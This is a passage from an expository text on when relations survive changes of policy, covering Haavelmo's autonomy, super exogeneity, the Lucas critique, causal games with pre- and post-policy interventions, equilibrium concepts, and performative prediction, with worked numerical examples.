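The idea that only some relations survive a change of policy is older than Lucas's paper. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) compared relations by their *autonomy*, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. He imagined the class of all structures that might describe the economy in any practically conceivable situation. A relation is more autonomous if it holds in a larger part of this class. His example of a relation with little autonomy is the link between the position of a car's throttle pedal and its top speed on a flat, dry road. A driver can rely on this link, but it may fail if any working part of the car changes, whereas the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold.

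Autonomy and invariance across environments are both relative to a set of possible changes. An invariance test compares environments for which there are data, whereas autonomy also covers structures nobody has observed. Haavelmo therefore distinguished a relation's autonomy from its persistence in past data, which depends on what happened to vary. Autonomy is also a matter of degree, while a set of features either is or isn't invariant over a given list of environments.

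His example of bank lending shows how a relation can be perfectly constant and still be useless for choosing a policy. In a simplified economy, prices rise when banks lend more than people save:

- rate of price change = k × (lending − saving)

A higher interest rate discourages borrowing and encourages saving, so prices fall if banks hold the rate above the level that balances the two. Now suppose that, to protect their reserves, banks raise the rate whenever lending exceeds saving and lower it in the opposite case:

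- rate of change of the interest rate = c × (lending − saving)

Dividing the first equation by the second shows that prices change k/c times as fast as the interest rate, and in the same direction. Anyone who used this relation to guide policy would raise interest rates to raise prices, and get the opposite result.

Data from more environments may not reveal the mistake if the policy is the same in all of them. Suppose an economist has data from 50 countries that differ in how much people save and how readily firms borrow. The ratio k/c contains neither of these, so it is the same in all 50 countries as long as k is the same and the banks follow the same rule. The relation therefore passes every test of invariance. A single country whose banks used a different c would reveal the mistake, because the ratio there would be different. Haavelmo concluded that no formal method could pick out the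 autonomous relation, and that the choice required hypotheses about how the economy works.

Econometricians later developed a condition that data can contradict, which *Exogeneity* (Engle, Hendry and Richard, 1983) calls *super exogeneity*. The definition splits the joint distribution of an outcome y and an explanatory variable z into the distribution of y given z and the distribution of z. The variable z is weakly exogenous if the first distribution alone contains all the information needed to estimate the quantities of interest. This requires that those quantities depend only on the parameters of the first distribution, and that the parameters of the two distributions can vary independently. The variable is super exogenous if, in addition, the parameters of the first distribution stay the same when an intervention changes how z is generated.

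The added condition is close to the definition of an invariant set, with z as the features and the interventions on z as the environments. Super exogeneity is more demanding because it also requires weak exogeneity, which concerns estimation within a single regime. But it requires constant parameters only for the part of the relation under study, which can be less demanding than invariant causal prediction's requirement that the whole conditional distribution stay the same. Tests of invariant causal prediction usually compare labelled environments, while an econometrician typically looks for breaks over time in the process that generates z and checks whether the relation between y and z shifts at the same dates.

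In the Phillips curve example, inflation is not super exogenous, because the intercept contains average inflation and the slope depends on the variance of inflation. If the test finds that a relation's parameters shift when policy changes, this supports Lucas's argument for that relation. If policy has changed markedly and the relation has held, this is evidence against the argument in that case. *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon, 1998) discusses super exogeneity among the conditions for reliable policy analysis. But the test can detect only failures caused by changes that occurred during the sample, so it has the same limit as a comparison of past environments.

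### An outcome that responds to the prediction

The same problem arises for a learner when its prediction affects the outcome. Return to the student example, where study (X1) and the noise e each have variance 1. Suppose a school moves teaching time from students with high predictions to students with low ones, so each point of prediction f(X) reduces knowledge by L:

- Y = X1 + e − L·f(X)

Before deployment there is no prediction, so the coefficient on study is 1 in every school. Once the learner deploys the parent predictor f = X1, knowledge becomes (1 − L)X1 + e. The prediction error is then e − L·X1, and the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1 + L², or 1.16 at L = 0.4. The parent predictor, which was correct in all the old environments, is now wrong in every school that uses it.

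Refitting the model on the new data gives a coefficient of 0.6, but deploying the refitted model changes the relation again. If the deployed predictor is f = a·X1, the coefficient in the resulting data is 1 − L·a, which is 0.76 for a = 0.6. The next two refits give about 0.70 and 0.72. The sequence approaches 1/(1 + L), or about 0.714, which is the solution of a = 1 − L·a. At this value, the deployed coefficient equals the one in the data it produces, and the error returns to 1, the variance of the noise. Each refit multiplies the distance from this value by −L, so repeated refitting converges only if L is between −1 and 1.

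An invariance test does not reveal this dependence if every school uses the same model. Before deployment, the test accepts study as an invariant set with a coefficient of 1. If all schools then deploy f = X1, it accepts study again, with a coefficient of 0.6. In both cases the relation is the same across schools, but neither coefficient is right for a school that deploys a different model. If some schools use the model and others don't, the test rejects study alone but accepts study together with the prediction, because Y = X1 − 0.4·f(X) + e holds in both groups. Under a single deployed model, the prediction is a multiple of study, so their effects cannot be estimated separately.

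The coefficient in this example changes because the school acts on the prediction, even though nobody forms expectations about the school's policy. This suggests that Lucas's conclusion does not depend on his account of how people decide. Castañeda and Guerrero (2019), in *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation*, make a similar point about expectations, using the example of a fuel tax. People may buy less fuel because it costs more, but they may also expect hard times and save, come to care more about the environment, or join a growing boycott against the government. A government that relied on data from years without a tax increase would misjudge any of these further responses.

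### Small changes and expected paths

In 2003, the economists Eric Leeper and Tao Zha defended a limited use of fitted relations. If a policy change is modest, people may take it for the usual variation around the old policy and not revise their expectations. In the Phillips curve example, suppliers who expect 2 per cent inflation would not conclude from a single year of 3 per cent that policy had changed, so output would rise by 0.5 per cent, as the old relation predicts.

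Lucas had rejected the related hope that people respond too slowly for the changes to matter over a few quarters. Some responses are immediate. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households spend a larger share of their remaining income right away because they expect their income to recover. Slow responses also do harm, which a government overlooks if it looks only a few quarters ahead. Neither point refutes Leeper and Zha, whose defence concerns small changes that people do not recognize as a new policy.

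Recent work accepts the defence within narrow limits. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, studies policies that a central bank carries out through a series of surprises. Wang considers the results most credible for short periods and moderate changes, and least credible when the surprises are large, persistent and all in one direction, since people may then conclude that the policy itself has changed. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, show how easily a useful policy can exceed these limits. They use data available at the end of 2005 to calculate the best path for the US federal funds rate over eight quarters. The path requires large surprises in several consecutive quarters, which they concede makes it less credible that people would keep being surprised.

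This defence works better for a small update to a model already in use than for a first deployment. In the school example, raising the coefficient from 0.70 to 0.75 shifts the relation between study and knowledge by only 0.02, while going from no model to a coefficient of 1 shifts it by 0.4.

In 2023, Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf proposed a way to evaluate larger changes. They assume that people care about the expected path of a policy instrument, such as interest rates, and not about the rule that produces it. People then behave the same way under any two rules that lead them to expect the same path. Under this assumption, an economist can predict the effects of a new rule by combining responses to past policy surprises, including announcements about future policy, so that they produce the path expected under that rule.

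For example, suppose that one kind of surprise raises the interest rate by 1 point this year and 0.5 next year, and reduces output by 0.6 per cent. Suppose also that announcing a rate 1 point higher next year reduces output by 0.3 per cent. A new rule would raise the rate by 1 point this year only. Subtracting half the announcement from the surprise gives this path, so the predicted effect on output is −0.6 + 0.15, or −0.45 per cent. The calculation doesn't require a model of preferences, and it works even if nobody has ever used the new rule.

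This approach does require that effects add up in this way and that past data contain enough different kinds of shock. Kitagawa and Martinalli note that the result holds for a large class of linear models if the researcher can measure responses to several distinct policy shocks. Wang finds that this approach usually needs more kinds of identified shock than one based on repeated surprises. Kitagawa and Martinalli had only three kinds for their eight-quarter path, and with so few, a central bank can control expectations at only some of the dates.

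The assumption about expected paths also fails for Lucas's own Phillips curve if inflation is treated as the instrument. Two policies may lead people to expect the same inflation but produce curves with different slopes, because one policy makes inflation less predictable.

For deployed models, the corresponding assumption is that people respond to the predictions they expect, not to how those predictions are calculated. But a driver deciding whether to install safety equipment needs to know the premium with and without it. The counterpart of the interest rate path is therefore the whole prediction function, which can differ between models in far more ways than an interest rate path over eight quarters can. Past models would need to have varied in all the ways that matter for the new one.

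### What can still be invariant

The strong version of this claim is that nothing about human behaviour is invariant, so data cannot show how people will respond to a new policy. Castañeda and Guerrero attribute a view of this kind to the economist Ludwig von Mises, who held that human action lacks the constancy that prediction requires. A weaker version, easily confused with the first, is that some relations are invariant, but not the ones the analyst fitted.

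Lucas's examples support only the weaker claim. In the Phillips curve, the fitted intercept and slope change, but the strength of the supply response, β, and the variance of market-specific price changes stay the same. Anyone who knows these two numbers can calculate the new relation from the new policy. For policy analysis in general, Lucas likewise proposed estimating how the behavioural coefficients depend on the policy rule instead of treating them as constants. He thought this was feasible for rules that people know and understand. He doubted that any conceivable model could forecast the consequences of a series of arbitrary, unannounced decisions, because the analyst would not know what people expected.

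Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, argue that Lucas overstated his case. They read him as claiming that nobody can identify the parameters of an economy in which policy also reacts to the outcomes it influences, and they blame this claim for delaying useful research on stabilization policy. Their objection to that claim is sound, since an economist can sometimes separate the two directions of influence, for instance when policy changes for reasons unrelated to the outcome. But the objection doesn't apply to the Phillips curve example, where the old coefficients give the wrong forecast even if they were estimated without error, because the new policy changes their true values.

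Even critics who reject Lucas's account of behaviour usually assume that something stays fixed. Castañeda and Guerrero replace constant coefficients with stable rules for how social norms form, while many economists treat preferences as the underlying constants. In the school example, the equation that includes the prediction stays the same for every value of a. But it also has limited autonomy in Haavelmo's sense, because if the school stopped moving teaching time in response to predictions, L would fall to zero and the equation would change.

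## The case for treating preferences and equilibrium as the fixed mechanisms

Even if behaviour changes with the deployed model, each agent's preferences, what it can observe, and the rule linking these to its choices may stay the same. A learner who knows all three can work out how agents would respond to a model that has never been deployed.

### Causal games

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a formal language for this idea. Its causal games add decision variables and utility variables to an ordinary causal model. A decision variable has no distribution until an agent chooses a decision rule, which gives the probability of each action for every possible observation. Arrows into a decision variable show what the agent can observe. A utility variable records an agent's payoff.

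Suppose a school chooses between a cheap test and a thorough one, and a student chooses between cramming and studying before seeing the test. The thorough test costs the school 1 more, and the school gains 2 if the student studies. Cramming works for the cheap test and studying for the thorough one. (The payoffs come from a game with abstract actions that Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, use to study commitment.)

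| | Student crams | Student studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap test | school 2, student 1 | school 4, student 0 |
| Thorough test | school 1, student 0 | school 3, student 2 |

The school is better off with the cheap test whatever the student does, so the student expects that test and crams. This is the only Nash equilibrium.

To show how such choices depend on each other, Hammond and colleagues give every variable an extra parent that represents its mechanism. For a decision this parent is the decision rule, and for any other variable it is the parameters of the variable's distribution. In the resulting *mechanised graph*, an arrow from a mechanism to a decision rule means that the agent's best rule can depend on that mechanism. The student's rule has arrows from the student's payoffs and from the school's rule. It has none from the school's payoffs, because a student who knows how the school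 picks its test doesn't need to know why. The school's rule likewise has arrows from the school's payoffs and the student's rule, so the two rules form a loop. (The graph allows for all possible payoffs. With the numbers above, the school's best choice does not depend on the student.)

The model also needs a *rationality relation* for each decision, which specifies the rules the agent may choose given the mechanisms that matter to it. The relation can allow more than one rule because the agent may be indifferent between several. One such relation is best response. If each agent makes a single decision, the Nash equilibria are the combinations of rules in which every agent's rule is a best response to the others.

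Hammond and colleagues point out that a game's mechanisms are not independent of each other, since a new rule for the school can change the student's rule. But no arrow in the graph leads into the payoffs, so on this view they keep the autonomy that decision rules lack. The graph also implies narrower invariances. If thorough tests became cheaper to run, the student's response to any given testing rule would stay the same, because the school's costs affect the student only through the rule the school chooses.

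### Secret and announced changes

If the school switches to the thorough test, the result depends on whether the student finds out before deciding how to prepare. Hammond and colleagues call an intervention *pre-policy* if agents know of it when they choose their rules, and *post-policy* if they do not.

| | Before the switch | Secret switch | Announced switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the thorough test | 0 | 1 | 1 |
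| Probability that the student studies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Distribution of payoffs given both choices | as above | unchanged | unchanged |
| School's payoff | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Student's payoff | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A secret switch changes the distribution of tests but no other behaviour. (Mishra and colleagues state that the leader gets 2 in this case, but their own payoffs give 1.) An announced switch also changes how the student prepares. The student follows the same principle in all three cases, choosing the best preparation for the test they expect.

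This can explain why the outcome's own mechanism sometimes appears to change, as when students absorb less from the same hours of study. Suppose that cramming and studying both take ten hours but produce 3 and 5 units of knowledge, and that the learner sees only the hours. Ten hours then yield 3 units before the switch and after a secret switch, but 5 units after an announced switch. The relation between hours and knowledge includes a decision about how to use the hours, even though it looked like a single mechanism.

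Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, interpret the distinction using repeated play. A change that affects only one round, after behaviour has settled, is post-policy because the agent cannot adapt to it. A change that lasts through all rounds is pre-policy because the agent can learn about it. A short trial of a new model may therefore be a different kind of intervention from its full deployment. If the school tried the thorough test on a few unsuspecting classes, it would find that students prepare the same way for both tests, and might wrongly conclude that the thorough test doesn't affect how students prepare.

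The school can also announce that it will use the cheap test with probability p. Cramming is then worth p to the student and studying 2(1 − p), so the student studies as long as p is below 2/3. The school's payoff in that range is 3 + p, which approaches 3.67 as p nears 2/3. Just above 2/3, the student crams and the school's payoff falls to about 1.67. A learner who fitted a smooth curve to responses at lower values of p would miss this drop, while one who knew the payoffs could predict it. *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar jump in rock, paper, scissors. If one player becomes slightly less likely to play rock, the opponent's best probability of playing paper falls to zero.

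### When only some agents know

Often only some agents learn of a change. Mishra and colleagues extend causal games to such cases by listing the interventions each agent can see. They prove that any combination of interventions can be broken down into an ordered series of basic steps: setting a variable, setting a mechanism, adding a variable, or removing one. Their algorithm applies these steps in order. After each step, the agents who see the game as it then stands choose their decision rules, and the algorithm fixes those rules before the next step. A later step can undo an earlier one, so an agent may respond to a change that never takes effect.

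In the school example, suppose there are many students and a share s of them hear about the thorough test. Those students study and the rest cram, so the school's average payoff is 1 + 2s. The switch raises that average only if more than half of the students hear about it. As the news spreads, more students study even though the test and the payoffs stay the same. A learner therefore has to know who is informed to predict the response.

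Mishra and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma to show that telling only one player about a reward can make the overall outcome worse. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, serve one year each if both cooperate and two years each if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Both therefore defect and serve four years in total. Now suppose that both will go free if both cooperate, but only Alice is told. If Bob cooperates, she now does equally well by cooperating or defecting, so she sees two equilibria. If she chooses between them at random while Bob defects, the expected total rises to 4.5 years. The example depends on this tie, because cooperating never leaves Alice better off than defecting, and on her assuming that Bob has heard the same offer.

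### Equilibrium as a constraint on joint behaviour

The school game has one equilibrium, so its payoffs determine what everybody does. Many games have several equilibria, so the same payoffs are compatible with different relations in the data. Hammond and colleagues analyse a job market in which half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A job is worth 5 to a worker, and getting a degree reduces a hard-working person's payoff by 1 and a lazy person's by 2. The firm sees only whether an applicant has a degree. It gains 3 from hiring a hard-working applicant, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from rejecting a hard-working one.

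In one equilibrium, everybody gets a degree, so half of all graduates are hard-working. In another, half of the hard-working people and none of the lazy ones get a degree, so every graduate is hard-working. In others, nobody gets a degree. For a learner predicting temperament from education, a degree is uninformative in the first equilibrium and conclusive in the second, although preferences, information and population are the same.

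Data from equilibrium play also leave out behaviour that a new policy might produce. If a lottery sent half of all workers to university and the firm knew this, a degree would reveal nothing about temperament. The firm would hire everybody, and the average worker's payoff would be 4.25. No equilibrium of the original game includes such a lottery, so equilibrium data would contain no example of it. Now suppose nobody used to get a degree, and the government sends everybody to university without the firm's knowledge. The payoff depends on how the firm treats graduates, whom it has never met, and could be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. If the firm does know, it hires them all and the payoff is 3.5.

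Even a relation that appears in the data may not describe a response. Suppose two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm earns 0 if it stays out and 1 if it enters alone, and each firm loses 1 if both enter. This game has three Nash equilibria: only firm A enters, only firm B enters, or each enters with probability 1/2. Suppose that across many such markets both firms enter in 10 per cent, A alone in 40 per cent, B alone in 40 per cent, and neither in 10 per cent. These frequencies result if firms play the random equilibrium in 40 per cent of markets and each of the other two in 30 per cent.

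Firm B enters 20 per cent of the markets that firm A enters, and 50 per cent of all markets. If a regulator announces that A must enter every market, B stays out of all of them. If B does not know about the order, it still enters 50 per cent. The observed 20 per cent is the wrong prediction in both cases, because it combines how the firms respond to each other with how often they play each equilibrium. The Nash condition requires only that each firm's rule be a best response to the other's. Several joint distributions satisfy that requirement, so it does not determine the percentage.

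### Candidates for the fixed rule

Nash equilibrium is only one way to link payoffs to behaviour. Under *rationalizability*, an agent may choose any action that is best given some belief about what the others will do, provided the belief allows only actions that are themselves rationalizable. *Correlated equilibrium* can be described using a mediator who draws a joint plan at random and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution of plans is an equilibrium if no agent, after hearing its part, expects to gain by departing from it. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* requires only that no agent expects to gain by committing to a fixed action before hearing its part.

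| Concept | What it assumes | What it predicts | What would falsify it if payoffs are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalizability | Agents are rational, know that the others are, and so on | A set of actions for each agent; a point if only one survives | An agent takes an action outside its set |
| Nash | Agents also anticipate each other's strategies correctly and randomize independently | One or more combinations of strategies; a point if there is only one | An agent could gain by changing its strategy alone |
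| Correlated | Agents are rational, share the same initial beliefs, and may have related information | A set of joint distributions, occasionally a point | An agent would gain by replacing one action with another whenever it takes the first |
| Coarse correlated | No fixed action would have served an agent better on average | A set at least as large as the correlated one | An agent would have gained by always taking one fixed action |

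The entry game shows how much each concept excludes. Whichever Nash equilibria firms play across markets, both enter in at most 25 per cent of them. Correlated equilibrium raises the limit to 33 per cent, which is reached when firms are advised "both enter", "only A enters" and "only B enters" a third of the time each, so that a firm told to enter expects to break even. Rationalizability sets no limit, because a firm does best to enter if it expects its rival to stay out, and to stay out if it expects its rival to enter. If both firms entered in 30 per cent of markets, that would be evidence against Nash equilibrium but not against correlated equilibrium.

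In this game coarse correlated equilibrium is the same as correlated equilibrium, because with only two actions, committing to one changes only the occasions when the firm would have taken the other. With more actions the two concepts can differ. Suppose two firms earn 10 each if they use the same technical standard and 0 otherwise. They coordinate on standard X half the time and on standard Z the other half, but whenever they use X, one firm implements it in a way that needlessly costs 1. That firm averages 9.5, and would average only 5 if it committed to one standard while the other firm kept alternating. Coarse correlated equilibrium therefore allows this behaviour, even though the firm could have earned 1 more each time it used X by avoiding the extra cost. Rationalizability and correlated equilibrium both exclude it.

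A wider solution concept is more likely to remain true after a change of policy, but it also predicts less. In *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, Kline and Tamer (2024) argue for correlated equilibrium as a compromise. It includes every mixture of Nash equilibria, so the analyst does not have to know how agents select among them. It is also easier to compute, because its conditions are linear in the probabilities. They allow other concepts too, provided that at least one solution exists for any payoffs. This excludes Nash equilibrium without randomization in games where no such equilibrium exists.

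### Estimating with one concept and predicting with another

The tests in the table require known payoffs, but an analyst usually has to estimate payoffs from behaviour, which requires a solution concept. Kline and Tamer argue that the concept used for estimation need not be the one used for prediction. Firms that have competed for years may have settled into a Nash equilibrium, so an analyst might use that concept to estimate their payoffs. After an unfamiliar policy change, the same firms may not anticipate each other correctly, at least at first. The analyst could then predict their behaviour with rationalizability, correlated equilibrium or a model of learning.

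The choice of equilibrium concept can matter a great deal at either stage. In the entry game, suppose the analyst knows that a firm entering alone earns 1, but doesn't know the loss d that each firm suffers if both enter. The observed frequencies are the same as before. Under Nash equilibrium, both firms enter as often as both stay out only if each enters with probability 1/2 in the random equilibrium, which requires d = 1. Correlated equilibrium requires only that firms do not regret entering, so 0.4 − 0.1d ≥ 0, or staying out, so 0.1 − 0.4d ≤ 0. Any d from 0.25 to 4 satisfies both conditions.

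Now suppose a government pays each entrant a subsidy of 0.5.

| Concept used to estimate d | Estimated d | Concept used to predict | Share of markets that both firms enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1 | Nash | 0 to 56% |
| Nash | 1 | correlated | 0 to 60% |
| Nash | 1 | rationalizability | 0 to 100% |
| Correlated | 0.25 to 4 | any of the three | 0 to 100% |

Replacing Nash with correlated equilibrium has little effect at the prediction stage but removes all precision at the estimation stage. The correlated estimate allows for a loss below 0.5, in which case the subsidy makes entry profitable even against a rival, so both firms always enter.

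Using two equilibrium concepts also weakens the claim about what is invariant. A causal game normally holds both the payoffs and the rationality relation fixed. If agents follow one concept before a change and another after it, only the payoffs stay fixed, and the analyst has to justify the new concept without data from the new situation.

### Doubts about payoffs and rationality

A more basic objection is that behaviour may reveal very little about payoffs. Years of data from the school would show that students prefer cramming to studying when they expect a superficial test, but not what they prefer when they expect a thorough one. Two students with identical records could therefore respond in opposite ways if the test became thorough. To predict the response, the analyst has to add assumptions, such as that the payoff equals the expected mark minus a penalty for effort. If such an assumption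 is wrong, the estimated payoffs may not be invariant either.

Kline and Tamer accept that data often narrow payoffs only to a range. They therefore calculate predictions for every value in the range and report the whole set. They prove that this set is sharp, meaning it excludes exactly what the data and assumptions rule out. A wide range of payoffs can still settle some questions. For example, if d is between 0.25 and 4, a subsidy above 4 would make both firms enter every market, whatever its exact value. This is a good defence of the method, but in making it they concede that knowing payoffs exist and stay fixed may be of little practical help.

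Agents may also fail to maximize their payoffs. Hammond and colleagues reply that a rationality relation can also describe limited rationality, for example by allowing any rule whose expected payoff is within ε of the maximum. In the school game, a student who expects the cheap test gets 1 less from studying than from cramming, so the student may study with probability at most ε. A student who expects the thorough test gets 2 less from cramming than from studying, so the student must study with probability at least 1 − ε/2. With ε = 0.5, announcing a switch from the cheap test to the thorough one raises the probability of studying from at most 50 per cent to at least 75 per cent. Once ε reaches 2/3, the two ranges meet and the model no longer implies an increase.

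The reply therefore works for small mistakes, if ε does not change with the policy. It also makes the framework harder to test. Hammond and colleagues note that a relation could describe agents who act at random or minimize their own payoffs, so data can refute a particular relation but not the general claim that some relation links payoffs to behaviour.

Learning systems also may not have stable preferences to estimate. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen is generally not an agent, because it keeps acting the same way when the effects of its actions change. The training process does count as an agent, because training in the changed environment would produce a different policy. A rival's frozen pricing model would therefore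 not adapt to a new competitor, even an announced one, until its owner retrained it. The training objective is the obvious candidate for a fixed preference, but Kenton and colleagues observe that developers may train a system in several phases with different goals.

They propose to settle such questions by experiment. In their example, a mouse on ice goes right because the cheese is usually there. If the cheese is usually put on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, it goes left. From many such changes, their algorithms infer which variables are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve. But the method measures behaviour after learning has settled, so objectives must stay the same at least until then. People may not meet this condition. In Castañeda and Guerrero's example, a fuel tax leads people to care more about the environment, so the policy changes their preferences.

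## The case for replacing invariance with stability under retraining

Agents' preferences are hard to estimate, and a learner may not need to know them. It could instead look only at the data that each deployed model produces. On this view, the learner should seek a model that still fits best after agents have responded to it, whether they gamed the features, improved the outcome or changed the mechanism behind it.

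### Stability and optimality

Perdomo and colleagues represent every possible response with a single function, the *distribution map* D. For a model with parameters θ, such as regression coefficients, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. The learner doesn't know D, but it can sample from D(θ) by deploying θ and observing the resulting data.

Let R(θ, φ) be the average loss of model φ on data that model θ produced. The *performative risk* of θ is R(θ, θ), its average loss on the data it produced.

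- A model θ is *performatively stable* if R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ, φ) for every model φ.
- A model θ is *performatively optimal* if R(θ, θ) ≤ R(φ, φ) for every model φ.

A model θ is stable if no other model does better on the data that deploying θ produces, so a learner who refits it has no reason to change it. A model is optimal if it does best when each model is judged on the data that its own deployment would produce. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) likens an optimal model to the leader's choice in a Stackelberg game, since the learner anticipates the response, and a stable model to a Nash equilibrium, since the learner takes the current data as given.

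The earlier example of costly score manipulation shows that the stable weight can differ from the optimal one. In that example, a weight of w on the test score led students to shift their scores by 4w in one direction or the other, and the error was lowest at w = 0.25. At that weight, the shifts have a variance of 1, and a regression on the resulting data gives the score a weight of 1/3. In general, the refitted weight is 1/(2 + 16w²), which equals w only at about 0.295. The error at this stable weight is 0.705, compared with 0.6875 at the optimum. Refitting misses the optimum because it treats the current amount of manipulation as fixed, although a lower weight would reduce it.

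### Why retraining can converge

In repeated retraining, the learner deploys a model, collects the data it produces, fits the best model to those data, and deploys that one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a unique stable model under a condition on three constants:

- *Sensitivity*, s: if the parameters of two models are a distance δ apart, their data distributions differ by at most sδ. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the average distance by which data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.
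- *Smoothness*, β: moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to the parameters) by at most β.
- *Strong convexity*, γ: the gradient grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the best fit.

The condition is that the ratio ρ = sβ/γ is below 1. To see why, suppose the learner deploys two models a distance δ apart, so their data differ by at most sδ. The best fit to the first set of data has a gradient of zero there, if it isn't at the edge of the allowed range. On the second set, its gradient is therefore at most βsδ. By strong convexity, a model with so small a gradient lies within βsδ/γ of the best fit to the second set. Refitting thus turns a gap of δ into a gap of at most ρδ. Now let one of the two models be the stable one. Refitting leaves it where it is, so the other model's distance from it shrinks by at least the factor ρ in every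 round. (In the school example, where predictions redirected teaching time, each refit cut the distance to the self-consistent coefficient of 0.714 to 40 per cent.)

Retraining can fail to converge as soon as ρ reaches 1. Suppose the learner predicts a single number θ under squared error, and the outcome is always 1 − θ. The prediction 1/2 is stable, but a learner that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

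A learner can lower ρ by penalizing large parameters, which raises γ. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the meaningful equilibria. For example, suppose the learner predicts θ, the outcome is 2θ − 1, and the loss is half the squared error, so ρ is 2. The only stable prediction is 1, which equals the outcome. Adding θ² to the loss reduces ρ to 2/3, and retraining then converges to a prediction of −1, but the outcome is −3.

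### An example with no stable model

The convergence theorem requires small changes in the model to have small effects. This is often false when somebody acts on a prediction only if it crosses a threshold. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the learner chooses θ between 0 and 1 under squared error. The outcome is 0 if θ exceeds 1/2, and 1 otherwise. For instance, θ could be the predicted risk of illness for a group of patients whom a hospital treats only if θ is above 1/2. Treatment always works, and without it all of them fall ill.

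No single prediction is stable. Any θ above 1/2 produces the outcome 0, and the best fit to that outcome is also 0. For any other θ, both are 1. Retraining therefore alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and each of these predictions has the largest possible error. The performatively optimal prediction is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4, but a learner who refits after deploying it moves to 1.

The alternation stops if the learner fits each model to all past outcomes, not just the latest one. Under squared error, each new prediction is then the average of the outcomes so far.

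| Round | Fitted to the latest outcome | Outcome | Fitted to all past outcomes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 3/5 | 0 |

From the third round on, the second method predicts 1/2 in odd rounds and 1/2 + 1/(2(t − 1)) in each even round t. The outcomes still alternate, but the predictions converge to 1/2.

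### Stable mixtures

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) use this behaviour to obtain a guarantee for any distribution map. They let the learner deploy a *mixture*, drawing a model at random from a list each time. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

The guarantee relies on *regret*, the learner's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps the average regret per round close to zero in the long run, even if an adversary chooses each loss after seeing the model. A population that responds to the deployed model is a special case of such an adversary.

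Suppose the algorithm deploys T models in turn and draws one data point from the distribution that each produces. Farina and Perdomo compare the uniform mixture over these models with any fixed alternative. In each round, the observed difference in loss equals, on average, the expected difference on that model's data. The mixture's expected disadvantage is therefore at most the average regret, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T for strongly convex losses and 1/√T for other convex losses. The argument assumes a bounded loss but no limit on sensitivity, and it extends to several learners who adapt at once.

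Fitting to all past data is a no-regret algorithm for strongly convex losses, which is why it works in the threshold example. Over the first 100 rounds of the second method, the average loss is about 0.275. Half of the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so the best fixed prediction for those data is 1/2, with a loss of 0.25. The uniform mixture is thus within 0.025 of stability, and after 1,000 rounds the gap is about 0.003. (Farina and Perdomo print a formula that puts the models at or just below 1/2. This cannot be right, since every outcome would then be 1 and so would their average.)

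A mixture of only two models can do as well. If the learner deploys 1/2 and 0.51 equally often, the average loss is 0.255 and the gap is 0.005. No mixture reduces the gap to zero. An average loss of exactly 1/4 would require predicting 1/2 every time, but then every outcome would be 1 and a prediction of 1 would be perfect.

This solution assumes that people respond to the model drawn for them. If they know only the mixture, they may behave differently. The guarantee also holds for any distribution map, but not for every loss. A follow-up paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), shows that even near-stable mixtures may not exist if the loss isn't convex. Its counterexample uses the loss 1 − (z − θ)², which rewards predictions for being far from the outcome z. If the outcome always equals the prediction, the learner's loss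 is always 1, while at least one of the fixed predictions 0 and 1 would have a loss at least 1/4 lower. Neural networks generally have losses that aren't convex in their parameters, so the theorem does not directly apply to them.

### The cost of finding a stable model

If the distribution map is continuous and the loss is strongly convex, a single stable model exists even when ρ is above 1. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding it can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Both problems are among the hardest in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve either one.

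The proof turns other hard problems into retraining problems. Suppose the learner chooses a vector x under squared error and the outcome is g(x). The best fit to the outcome is g(x), so a stable model is a point where g(x) = x. Let T be any function whose fixed points are hard to find, and set g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x). Then g has the same fixed points as T, but if λ is small, g changes only slightly faster than x, so ρ is barely above 1.

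The difficulty therefore begins almost as soon as the convergence theorem stops applying. It persists even if the loss is quadratic and the outcome is a linear function of the parameters plus a constant. For a stability gap of 0.001, Anagnostides and colleagues' bound implies that the general problem is hard even with ρ limited to about 1.07. They also prove that any method that learns about the population only by retraining needs exponentially many retraining steps in the worst case. These results concern models with many parameters and worst-case distribution maps, so they do not show that typical populations are this difficult. With one parameter and a continuous response, repeatedly halving the range would find a stable model quickly.

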